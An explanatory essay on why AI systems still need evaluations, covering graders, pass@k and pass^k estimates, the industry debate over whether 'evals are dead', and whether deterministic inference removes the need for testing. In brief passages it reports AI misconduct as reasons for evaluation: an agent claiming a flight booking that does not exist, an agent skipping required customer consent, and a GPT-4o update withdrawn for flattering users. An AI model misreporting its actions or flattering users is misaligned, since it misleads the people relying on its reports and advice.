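# Why AI Systems Still Need Evaluation as They Improve

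## What an evaluation is and how repeated success is measured

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system tasks and scores what it does. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a product is ready for customers. Ordinary software has tests too, but a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same request differently on different runs, and nobody can list every request it will receive. So developers estimate its quality from a sample of tasks. People who build with these models disagree about whether they will still need evaluations as the models improve, and much of that disagreement is about what the scores mean.

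A company might have a program that reads invoices. Someone gives it a scanned page, a language model inside the program reads the page, and the program returns the total due. This is a simple example of document extraction, which means turning a page, scan or PDF into correct text, tables or named data fields.

### The parts of an evaluation

To evaluate its invoice reader, the company might collect 200 old invoices for which a bookkeeper has recorded the correct totals. Each invoice, together with the instruction to return the total, is a task. One run of the program on one task is an attempt (many papers say "trial"). The grader is the rule, person or model that decides whether the output is right. Here it can be a line of code that compares the program's total with the bookkeeper's. The score summarizes the grader's decisions, so 188 correct totals out of 200 give a score of 94%.

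Most of the difficulty is in the grader. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a guide for engineers, works through an example similar to the invoice reader. Its program reads shop receipts and decides which expenses need an audit. The guide grades the total by exact match and the merchant's name by a looser text comparison, and it uses a model judge (a language model used as a grader) to look for missing items. On the first run, the grader marked the merchant's name wrong 85% of the time. Most of those errors were differences in capitalization or in wording, such as "Shell Gasoline" against "Shell Oil #2144", and none of them seemed to affect an audit decision. The program also missed a handwritten X on about half the receipts that had one. That error rate was lower, but by the guide's cost model the fault would cost $75,000 a year even if only one receipt in a hundred had an X.

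Grading is harder when a system takes actions as well as giving answers. An AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, may report that it has booked a flight when no booking exists. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) graded customer-service agents this way in *τ-bench*. A second model played the customer, and the agent passed only if the shop's final database was identical to the correct one and the agent's replies contained the facts the customer needed. They acknowledged that a bad run could still pass, since an agent might process a return without first getting the customer consent that the shop's policy required.

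An ordinary software test is simpler. A function that adds 20% tax to 100 should return 120 every time, so the programmer writes down that expected output, runs the test once and treats any failure as a bug. According to OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, such tests are not enough for AI systems because model output varies. Some tasks also have no single expected output. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of a tool that invents a company motto, for which many answers would be fine. An invoice does have exactly one correct total, but a model that reads it correctly once may misread it the next time, so the test result is the percentage of readings that are correct.

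### Benchmarks and application tests

A benchmark is a shared evaluation for comparing models. An application test is an evaluation that one team builds for its own product and data, such as the company's 200 invoices. Nobody could rank models in general from one company's invoices, and a general document-reading benchmark would not show the company how a model handles the one supplier who prints the total in the margin. OpenAI makes the same distinction between "frontier evals" and "contextual evals" in *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025).

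Another reason to keep the two apart is that a score measures the whole set-up, not just the model. Agents run inside a harness, the software that supplies instructions and tools and carries out the model's commands. *Lecture 12* of Lambert's course on training language models cites an extreme case from a benchmark of small interactive puzzles. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one built by hand for the purpose. A company whose harness differs from the benchmark's should expect a different score.

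The terminology is not settled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), backed by nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. It notes that others often call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

### Why two runs can differ

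A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Suppose a smudge on the invoice leaves the model with a probability of 90% on the correct digit, 8, and 10% on the digit 3. About one run in ten will then return the wrong total from the same input. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one unusual pick early in a long answer can change the rest of the answer. This random sampling is the main source of non-determinism, which means that the same request can produce different outputs on different runs.

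A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring token. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the 90–10 split between 8 and 3 becomes roughly 99 to 1; at 2, it becomes 75 to 25. Sebastian Raschka stresses that the setting does not change what the model has learned, because it acts only after the model has done its scoring. Developers can also skip the draw and take the likeliest token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, small numerical differences in large computing systems can change the output, according to *Lec 10*, Columbia University lecture notes on text generation.

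Random sampling also changes scores on whole benchmarks. During work on Olmo 3, an open model, Lambert's team ran 14 models three times each and measured how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 1.48 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a much larger multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Lambert advises readers to treat a gap of about one point between the scores in two companies' press releases as noise.

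### Three ways to count success

Because one attempt shows so little, evaluators often have a system attempt each task several times and report up to three figures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. The usual formula for pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Yao and colleagues added pass^k in 2024 because a customer-service agent has to perform consistently across many customers.

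If a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

```
pass@1 = c / n
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. For a set of tasks, evaluators calculate each figure for every task and then average the results.

The same attempts can give very different scores on pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. Suppose the invoice reader tries one smudged page six times and gets the total right five times, so n = 6 and c = 5. Pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. For k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose a group of four from the six attempts. Pass@4 is one minus the share of groups in which all four attempts failed. Only one attempt failed, so there are no such groups, and pass@4 is 1 − 0/15, or 100%. Pass^4 is the share of groups in which all four attempts succeeded. Five groups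 leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

Counting groups of four gives an estimate of 33%. Each group is a fair trial of whether four runs in a row succeed, so the average over groups is fair too. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives 48%. This shortcut is too high on average because the observed rate, 5/6, is itself an estimate from six runs and depends partly on luck. Chen and colleagues showed that the matching shortcut for pass@k is also biased, but comes out too low.

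The bias appears in recent results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark in which every model attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Its pass^20 figures come from a shortcut of this type, which gives 11.75% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts in only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

Both formulas also rest on assumptions, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states for pass@k: the attempts must be independent of one another, and n should be reasonably large compared with k. Six attempts are few for k = 4. The estimate of pass^4 for any one task can then only be 100%, 33%, 7% or 0%. The 100% for pass@4 in the invoice example means that fewer than four of the six attempts failed, but it doesn't show that four failures cannot happen. Averaging over many tasks makes the overall estimate less coarse. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues,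 2026) also used six attempts and k = 4, but over 544 questions. Averaging cannot correct a wrong choice of n. *Beyond Pass@k* objects to running one program against many test cases and entering the number of test cases as n. The equivalent for invoices would be to check six fields on one reading of a page and count them as six attempts.

Pass@1 alone doesn't show whether a model fails consistently on certain tasks or occasionally on all of them. Imagine two invoice readers that both score 50%. The first always succeeds on half of the suppliers' layouts and always fails on the other half, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%. The second is right half the time on every layout, so its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%. Real models fall between these two. In the business benchmark, GPT-6 Astra was near the first type. Its pass@1 was 58.31% and its pass^20 was 46.89%, so most of its successes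 came on tasks that it could do nearly every time. Kimi-K3 was closer to the second. It solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was 17.60%.

### Which figure suits which use

Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a wrong answer and try again. A clerk with the paper invoice on the desk can see that the total is wrong and press the button again, so the clerk only needs a right answer to turn up soon. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting someone who already knows how to check the answers pick the best of k. Their strongest Codex variant solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and tests to pick out a working program. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers had to choose among the attempts without the tests. Taking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average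 probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems.

Pass^k suits a process that runs unattended. If the invoice reader pays suppliers overnight, a wrong total leads to a wrong payment because no one is there to ask for another try. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, adopts pass^k on the grounds that retries are impractical in such settings. The right value of k depends on how many times in a row the process must succeed. A supplier who bills monthly sends twelve nearly identical invoices a year. If the true chance of reading each one correctly were 5/6, the chance of a year without an error would be about 11%.

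Pass@1 is still useful here because it is the best guide to what share of all payments will be wrong. Pass^k helps show whether the company can count on a given kind of invoice being paid correctly. Strictly, though, it covers only repeats of an identical request, and next month's invoice will have a new date and amount. So Kelly and colleagues also grouped their questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model answered all four correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 was 97.5% on single questions and 92.4% on families.

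### How tests age

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Lambert, this tends to happen at 90 to 95% because answer keys contain mistakes. Teams keep regression tests to catch the loss of an ability the system already had. Anthropic recommends turning tests that an agent now passes reliably into regression tests, which should then stay close to 100%, so any fall is a sign that something has broken. Drift is change over time in a system's behaviour or in the requests it receives. For example, a supplier may redesign its invoices, or the model's provider may alter the model without changing its name.

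## Three views on whether evaluation will fade

In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, the consultant Hamel Husain (2024) blamed nearly all failed AI products on the lack of a robust evaluation system. Other well-known people in the industry agreed, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said evals were "surprisingly often all you need" (quoted in *The Return of the Eval*, 2026). By 2025, though, software developers were sharing posts that said evals were dead.

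The dispute that followed mixes three views. The first is that evaluation will be needed however good the models become. The second is that the need will fade as models improve. The third is that most products can do without formal tests even now, because logs, hands-on checking and good judgment work better. Nobody prominent on any side seems to think that an AI product needs no checking.

### Checking a perfect model

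Husain teaches a course on evals with Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist. In August 2025 they published a short answer to a question from their students, *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years*. They said yes, even if models became perfect, because someone would still have to check that the model was solving the right problem. A model cannot read its user's mind, and people often find out what they want only when they see what the model does. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them define those criteria. Husain calls this "criteria drift" in a later talk, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*.

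In *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast, Husain described a conversation from the logs of Nurture Boss, an assistant that answers messages for apartment managers. A prospective tenant asked for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant searched the listings, replied that none had a study, and politely ended the conversation. Husain marked this as a failure, though many people would pass it, because the managers wanted to rent out apartments and the assistant should have handed the customer to a human. A far more capable model could easily make the same mistake if nobody had told it about the handoff.

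This is a good argument for reading outputs, but a weaker one for keeping tests. Once the company adds the handoff to its instructions, a capable enough model will follow it. Shankar mostly agrees, and said on the podcast that teams can fix many failures by correcting the prompt. She ends up with only four to seven automated evals, for the failures that persist. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) also advise against writing tests before building a feature, because nobody can guess what will break. They report spending 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, but most of that effort goes into understanding failures.

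A later version of their guide, *AI Evals*, repeats the answer about the future word for word but recommends different work. In 2025 Shankar told listeners not to let a language model take the first notes on what had gone wrong. In the newer guide, a person annotates at least 30 logs, and then an AI agent searches the rest for similar failures, which the person accepts or rejects. So the human labour they recommend has already shrunk, although they think the need is permanent.

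### The argument from non-determinism

Braintrust, which sells a platform for running evals, starts from a different place. Braintrust's *Why are evals important?* lists six common troubles, such as a product that behaves differently after a model upgrade, and traces them all to non-determinism. To reach the conclusion that evaluation is a lasting need, the argument requires more steps than that:

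1. The same request can produce different outputs on different runs.
2. Users will send requests that nobody thought of in advance, and a small change in a request can change the result.
3. Even as models improve, some failures will stay frequent or costly enough to matter.
4. Running and scoring a sample of tasks gives a useful estimate of how often a system fails, and costs less than the failures would.
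5. Models, products and uses keep changing, so old estimates go out of date.
6. No cheaper source of information, such as user complaints, monitoring or the model's own checking, does the same job in time.

Therefore developers will go on needing evaluations.

Braintrust states the first premise and gives examples of the fifth. People who expect the need for evaluation to fade would reject the third. People who prefer logs and hands-on checking would reject the sixth, and perhaps the fourth.

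The first premise supports the argument less than Braintrust suggests. Braintrust's main example is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the new version flattered users. By Braintrust's account, OpenAI had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the flattery was a general shift in behaviour, and it would have been just as bad in a model that gave identical replies to identical requests. Braintrust calls the episode "entirely preventable" with the right evals, but someone at OpenAI would have had to think of measuring flattery before the release.

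Braintrust's founder, Ankur Goyal, tells a story that supports the same conclusion on 1Password's podcast *Zero-Shot Learning*. Before ChatGPT, his earlier company, Impira, extracted data from documents such as bank statements and invoices for banks and accountants. Changes that improved results on invoices sometimes broke extraction from bank statements. The company then spent six months debating whether to adopt a newer model that did better on some documents and worse on others. Once it had built a proper testing tool, it switched in two weeks. Goyal went on to sell such a tool, so he has an interest in presenting the story favorably. Still, the problem he describes came from changing the system, which is the fifth premise, and removing the randomness would not have fixed it.

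The second premise is also in some tension with the fourth. According to O'Reilly's *Evals are not all you need*, tests written before a launch cover only the behaviour the team anticipated. If users' requests are so hard to foresee, a team's sample of tasks may leave out the ones that cause the damage.

### Why better models might make tests unnecessary

In *AI evals are dead. Long live AI evals*, Max Musing describes how newer models made his tests too easy. His company, Basedash, sells an AI data analyst that answers business questions by writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. At first the analyst combined tables wrongly, invented columns and made small errors with dates, so the company concentrated on technical correctness. As the models improved, Musing would spend half a week on a tricky test, and the next model would pass it at once. He now calls the translation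 of questions into SQL a solved problem.

If this happens in task after task, writing tests starts to look like a waste of effort. *The Return of the Eval* describes teams that spent weeks labelling correct answers by hand before one jump in the models' reasoning removed the failures they were working on. Testing also becomes more expensive as errors become rarer, because a team has to run more tests to find each one, and at some point it may cost less to accept the occasional mistake. On this view, a capable enough model is reliable, and a company would have no more reason to keep testing it than to keep testing a pocket calculator.

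A related argument, known by the slogan "the model is the product", is that the value of an AI product lies mostly in the model, so each new model absorbs more of what other companies have built around the old one. Husain and Shankar link to talks for and against it. In *Are evals dead?*, Rogerio Chaves describes the version about testing, which is that the AI labs will take care of quality and application developers need not bother. He agrees that the labs have already worked so hard on general qualities like helpfulness that a product team learns little by scoring them again. But he thinks the full claim holds only if a product adds nothing to the model, or if the labs take charge of every domain. An accounts department, for example, has its own rules about which invoices need a second signature, and no lab is responsible for those. A strong model could read and apply the rules, though,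 so this reply shows only that somebody has to supply them.

Musing's evidence comes from one company, and he gives no error rates. Checking his claim that the analyst "almost never" makes technical mistakes requires measurement, and the tests that every model now passes could still catch regressions. Critics also argue that a model can become more capable without becoming equally reliable.

Individual tests expired quickly at Basedash, but Musing still sees a need for testing. The product still fails in other ways. It may overlook what a particular business cares about, fail to point out something the user hadn't asked about, or choose an unpersuasive chart. He wants new evals for these failures, based on real use and on whether people trust and adopt the answers.

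### Logging, quality assurance and taste

Alex Reibman runs AgentOps, which raised venture capital to sell evals. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, he says most AI teams don't need them. He argues that AI labs need evals to compare models in general, but a company with a product needs "logging, QA, and taste". Logging means recording what the system did. QA, or quality assurance, means having people inside the company try the product and look for faults. Taste is the ability to recognize a good result.

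Reibman mainly complains that vendors sell ready-made scores for things like relevance and toxicity, when a product's quality depends on details only its makers understand. He quotes a friend at an AI voice company that doesn't buy evals. The friend said evals were too central to the product to outsource, and that the team usually saw the system's limits while working on it and heard about the rest from customers.

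One of his examples is a company whose AI edits videos on request. Someone has to decide whether an edit is good, but engineers don't want to spend their days labelling clips, and the experienced editors the company hires disagree with one another. This makes formal testing difficult, because a score means little if the graders can't agree, but it may not rule it out. Anthropic describes how Descript, which also has a video-editing agent, judged separately whether the agent broke anything, whether it did what the user asked, and whether it did it well. Descript began with human graders and later moved to model judges that use the product team's criteria, with people checking the judges from time to time. Separating the questions lets a team measure the parts on which people agree, even if how well the edit was done stays partly a matter of taste.

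Reibman's other example supports testing. A consumer goods company wanted to replace some customer surveys with simulated customers, played by language models. To check whether this worked, he proposed asking a large group of people and the simulated group the same question, such as how they feel about coconut chocolate, and comparing the answers with a standard statistical test. He points out that this needs only a spreadsheet, not a vendor's dashboard. But it is still an application test, so his case against buying evals is much stronger than his case against having them.

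### How "evals are dead" spread

The slogan was persuasive largely because of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent and one of the most admired AI products of 2025. Lenny Rachitsky, the podcast's host, recalled that a leading engineer on Claude Code had said on another show that the team did no evals and went by "vibes", meaning they used the product and judged how it felt. Others repeated the claim on X. According to Chaves, around the same time the head of Helicone wrote "f*** evals!", Reibman called evals a scam, and the death of evals became the topic of the week.

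The host of the podcast episode *Evals are the new PRD* (a PRD is a product requirements document) told his guest, Goyal, that someone who had been promoting evals inside a company contacted him the day a post about Claude Code spread widely. The person's boss had heard that Claude Code didn't use evals, and the person asked whether they had been doing it all wrong.

Critics of the slogan answered that coding agents are unusual. Chaves gave four reasons. Labs can train models on code especially well because a computer can check the result, and the agents are meant for any codebase rather than one company's private systems. Their users are programmers who notice mistakes and complain loudly. The mistakes also tend to do little harm, since the programmer corrects the agent and carries on. Shankar added that Anthropic had already tested the underlying Claude models on many coding benchmarks,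 so the Claude Code team was relying on its colleagues' evals. Goyal pointed out that at Anthropic the people who train the model, build the product and use it all work in the same company, whereas an engineer at a healthcare start-up may not understand what a doctor is asking for.

Anthropic's account supports part of each story. Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. The team added evals later, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then for broader habits such as writing more code than the job needs. Anthropic says teams can get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition, but that this stops working once a product is in use and growing. Users report that the agent feels worse, and the team can't tell whether they are right.

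So Claude Code is decent evidence that an excellent product can start without formal evals if its makers are also its users, but it does little to show that a product can continue without them. Its popularity was never good evidence about whether products need evals. Rachitsky noticed that when programmers began moving to Codex, a rival from the strongly pro-eval OpenAI, the same reasoning would have favored evals.

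In December 2025 Goyal met Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of the web company Vercel, for Latent Space's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025). They mostly discussed how much effort to put into each way of learning what works, rather than whether to test. Informal impressions take almost no effort and rigorous evals take a great deal, and the best teams choose the mixture deliberately. They also discussed how teams were moving away from trying to assemble a complete set of ideal answers in advance. The better practice was to find odd behaviour in the logs, reproduce it and keep it as a test, which makes logging and evals parts of one process.

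A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, showed a post by Husain that jokingly listed "Evals are dead" as an example of tech ragebait.

### A quarrel partly about a word

Goyal considers the claim about Claude Code false because he defines evals broadly enough to include a vibe check, with the user's brain as the scoring function. Shankar's definition is almost as broad. It includes monitoring and A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. If all of this counts, every careful team does evals and no successful product could be a counterexample.

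Reibman, who takes the opposing position, similarly writes that a team that builds good software is already using evals: "They're called product requirements." He, Husain and Chaves give similar practical advice, although one of them thinks evals are a scam. All three agree that ready-made scores are close to useless and that a company has to define quality for itself.

Chaves calls it petty to insist that manual evaluation is evaluation too, and asks the more useful question of whether a team should write its tests down. If an engineer tries the invoice reader on a few pages and likes the results, nobody can repeat that check next month and compare. A file of 200 invoices with known totals makes the comparison possible. The answer still varies by product. Chaves accepts that a team may do well with live comparisons and only a few written tests if it has many users and its mistakes do little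 harm. That approach is riskier for an invoice reader that pays suppliers overnight, because a misread total could cause a wrong payment.

### Who has something to sell

Most of the people in this dispute earn money from one of the answers.

| Who | Position | What they sell |
|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar | The need will last | A course on evals; Husain also works as a consultant |
| Goyal, of Braintrust | The need will last | A platform for evals and logging |
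| Chaves, of LangWatch | Most teams need evals, in differing amounts | Tools for evals and monitoring |
| Musing, of Basedash | Old tests wear out and new kinds must replace them | An AI data analyst |
| Reibman, of AgentOps | Most teams need logging, QA and taste | Monitoring tools for AI agents |
| Anthropic | Teams should build evals early | AI models and agents |

A lot of money is involved. Husain and Shankar had taught more than 2,000 people by September 2025, and their later guide, *AI Evals*, puts the number above 5,000. Rachitsky called their course the highest-grossing on Maven, the site that hosts it. Braintrust has about 100 employees, and press reports in October 2024 put its valuation at $150 million. Its customers include Vercel, so the December debate was between a vendor and an executive at one of its customers. Also in October 2024, the notes to Latent Space's *Production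 AI Engineering starts with Evals* (2024) put the number of funded start-ups selling operational tools for language models at well over 60.

Reibman seems to be arguing against his own interest, but this makes him more believable by less than it normally would, because he also says that vendors who advertise evals really make their money from logging, which AgentOps sells. Helicone sells logging too, and both companies can do well if customers stop buying evals but keep recording everything their systems do. Musing's company benefits if customers believe that AI has mastered SQL. The labs have interests on both sides. They gain if people trust a new model without testing it, but Anthropic also points out that teams with evals can adopt new models in days instead of weeks.

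Some support comes from people with less at stake. The independent programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers a robust approach to evals the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and ones built on hope, and he noted that the guide he was recommending grew out of a paid course. But commercial interest is so common here that it can't decide the matter, and much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

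- If the same request always produced the same output, would developers still need tests? If they wouldn't, the argument from non-determinism rests on a technical property that engineers might remove.
- Do models become reliable as fast as they become capable? People who expect the need to fade are counting on something close to this.
- How rare must a failure be before finding it costs more than tolerating it? The answer will differ between a chatbot that suggests recipes and a program that pays invoices.
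- When models master a task, do people stop there, or do they hand over harder work that can fail in new ways? Musing's experience suggests the latter, but it is one company's experience.
- How often have people been right when they declared a task solved?
- Do logs, customer complaints and a model's own checks reveal failures soon enough to prevent serious harm? The case for replacing formal tests depends on it.

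## Whether removing randomness would end the need for tests

Braintrust's case for testing starts from non-determinism, which engineers have largely worked out how to remove. They can make a language model return the same text whenever it receives the same request. A company using such a model would still need to find out how often the text was wrong, and to check again whenever the model changed.

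An answer can vary for four reasons. The software picks tokens at random, the traffic on the provider's server affects the arithmetic, people word the same request in different ways, and companies change the system behind a model's name. Determinism removes the variation caused by random picks and traffic, but answers can still change when the wording or the system changes.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

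The simplest way to remove randomness is greedy decoding, which developers usually request by setting the temperature to zero. Some providers no longer allow this. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company dropped the temperature setting from its interface in October 2026, and the new version returns an error if a request includes it. Answers still vary even where developers can set the temperature to zero.

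*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the usual explanation for this randomness was mostly wrong. That explanation was that a graphics chip (GPU) runs many calculations at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. But when the company's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

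The real cause begins with rounding. A computer stores only so many digits of each number, so the order in which it adds a list can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers whose true sum was zero and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

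A language model computes every token from many such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which is larger when more people are using the service. When the batch is large, the chip can give each sum to a single core, which adds the numbers in order. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial totals at the end. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the numbers used to compute someone's answer, even though the server would produce the same numbers again if it received the same batch.

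Those last digits usually make no difference, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then continues the recipe from the new word.

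Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant routines, called kernels, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

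Queens is part of New York City, so both versions were right where the answers first differed. The experiment measured whether the answers matched, not whether they were correct. If the model had given the wrong birthday, the repaired kernels would have produced the same wrong birthday 1,000 times.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probability of each token changed when they mixed each test question into batches of other questions. They ran four fairly small open models on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed significantly, and by similar amounts across that range, while those near 0 or 1 changed much less. The pattern was about the same for every model and chip. Fu and colleagues infer that a model will be steadier if more of its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or if it writes shorter answers.

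A stronger model may have fewer near-ties, which gives some support to people who expect the problem to fade. But a model can also put 99% of the probability on a wrong digit. An invoice reader that did this would pay the same wrong amount almost every time.

### What identical answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, has since cut the slowdown to about 34%.

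Deterministic output is harder to provide when only some requests need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one such request forced a whole batch onto the slower kernels, and the server produced 56% less text per second. That may be why companies mostly keep deterministic output for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) instead gets identical answers by padding batches so that the calculations keep the same shape, and its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant systems. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can also change what the kernels receive, so determinism has to hold across the whole system. These are engineering problems, though, and the slowdown is shrinking quickly enough that it would be unwise to rest the case for evaluation on them.

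Joshi and colleagues object to the goal of removing randomness. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides what developers most need to know. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers paraphrased or reordered those prompts. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and combine the results performed much worse without randomness. Rare dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times.

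Most of these objections apply to greedy decoding, and they apply less to batch invariance. A server can sample randomly and still give repeatable results by starting from a recorded number (a seed) that always leads to the same sequence of picks. *CoRun*'s guarantee also covers sampling. A developer could then run 100 seeds to see the range of answers and replay any one of them exactly.

Whether deterministic tests miss dangerous outputs depends on how the product runs. If a company tests at temperature zero but serves customers with sampling on, its tests will miss an output that appears once in a thousand runs. If it also serves customers at temperature zero, nobody will get that output from that exact prompt. But Joshi and colleagues note that anyone who finds a harmful prompt can then rely on it every time. They accept that bit-for-bit determinism is extremely valuable for debugging,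 regression tests and some audits. For general use, they would prefer a model whose mix of answers stays stable, or at least one whose answers keep the same meaning when the wording changes.

### Repeating an error exactly

Suppose determinism had no drawbacks, and the invoice company could choose between two readers. One is random and has a 94% chance of reading any invoice correctly on any run. The other is deterministic, so it reads 94% of invoices correctly every time and misreads the other 6% every time, but nobody knows which ones. If 10,000 invoices arrive next month, each reader will misread about 600.

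The company tests each reader once on 200 invoices, which it picks at random. The expected score is 94% in both cases, and so is the typical error in that score:

```
standard error = √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 1.7 percentage points
```

The 95% margin of error is therefore a little over three points either way for both readers. The deterministic reader removes chance from the choice of tokens, but its measured accuracy still depends just as much on which 200 invoices the company happened to pick, so determinism doesn't reduce the number of invoices the company has to test.

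Even if a system had no randomness, no one could test every possible request. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 twenty-word combinations. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to run.

Ordinary programs are mostly deterministic, and programmers still test them. A few tests are often enough, because a programmer can read the line that adds 20% tax and see that if it works for 100, it will work for 250. Nobody can yet read the billions of numbers in a language model that way. A correct total on one scan is weak evidence that the model will correctly read another scan with a different smudge, and a deterministic model may still give different answers to two wordings of the same question. Randomness also explains only part of models' unreliability. On Humanity's First Exam, whose questions are easy for people, Kelly and colleagues traced about half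 of the models' reliability shortfall to prompts the models failed on every run.

Removing randomness would end the need for repeated tests where someone can list every input. An app might have 400 button labels to translate into Finnish. With a deterministic model, a translator could check all 400 outputs once, and nobody would need to check them again until the model or a label changed. But then the company may as well store the 400 translations and stop using the model. Companies mostly pay for language models to handle requests that nobody has written down in advance.

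### What a developer gains

Identical answers would still make testing easier. Suppose the random invoice reader misreads an 8 as a 3 on a smudged page, on one run in ten. A developer who tries the page ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the fault. If the developer then changes the instructions and gets ten correct readings in a row, that is weak evidence of a fix, because there was a 35% chance of getting them even if the change did nothing. It takes 29 correct readings to bring that chance below 5%. If a deterministic reader misread the page, one run would show the fault, and one more would show whether the change had fixed it on that page.

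Repeat runs also become unnecessary. To measure pass^4 with six attempts at each of 200 invoices, an evaluator has to run the random reader 1,200 times. A deterministic reader has the same pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 on any given scan, so 200 runs are enough, and the company could use the other 1,000 on invoices it hasn't tried.

If the company uses greedy decoding to make its reader deterministic, the reader will always choose the most probable digit. On a page where the correct digit has a probability of 90%, it will be right every time. But on a page where the wrong digit has a probability of 60% and the correct one 40%, it will always get the total wrong, while a reader that samples at random would get it right four times in ten. A clerk who runs the page again will see the same mistake, and can't use disagreement between runs to tell that the page is hard.

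These gains last only while everything else stays the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, studied two diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token after another. With fixed settings and the same random numbers, repeated runs matched exactly. The researchers then changed one setting at a time. Across different batch sizes, one model's accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but any two batch sizes gave different answers to 12% of the questions on average. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a change in the GPU set-up altered about six of that model's answers in a thousand, but its accuracy stayed at 73.5%. The answers that became wrong cancelled out the ones that became right, so a team that compared only total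 scores would miss the changes.

### Models that change under the same name

A developer who rents a model over the internet can't keep everything else the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that a temperature of zero or a fixed seed reduces variation within one version of a model, but doesn't guarantee that the provider will still serve that version tomorrow. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek moved it through ten documented releases.

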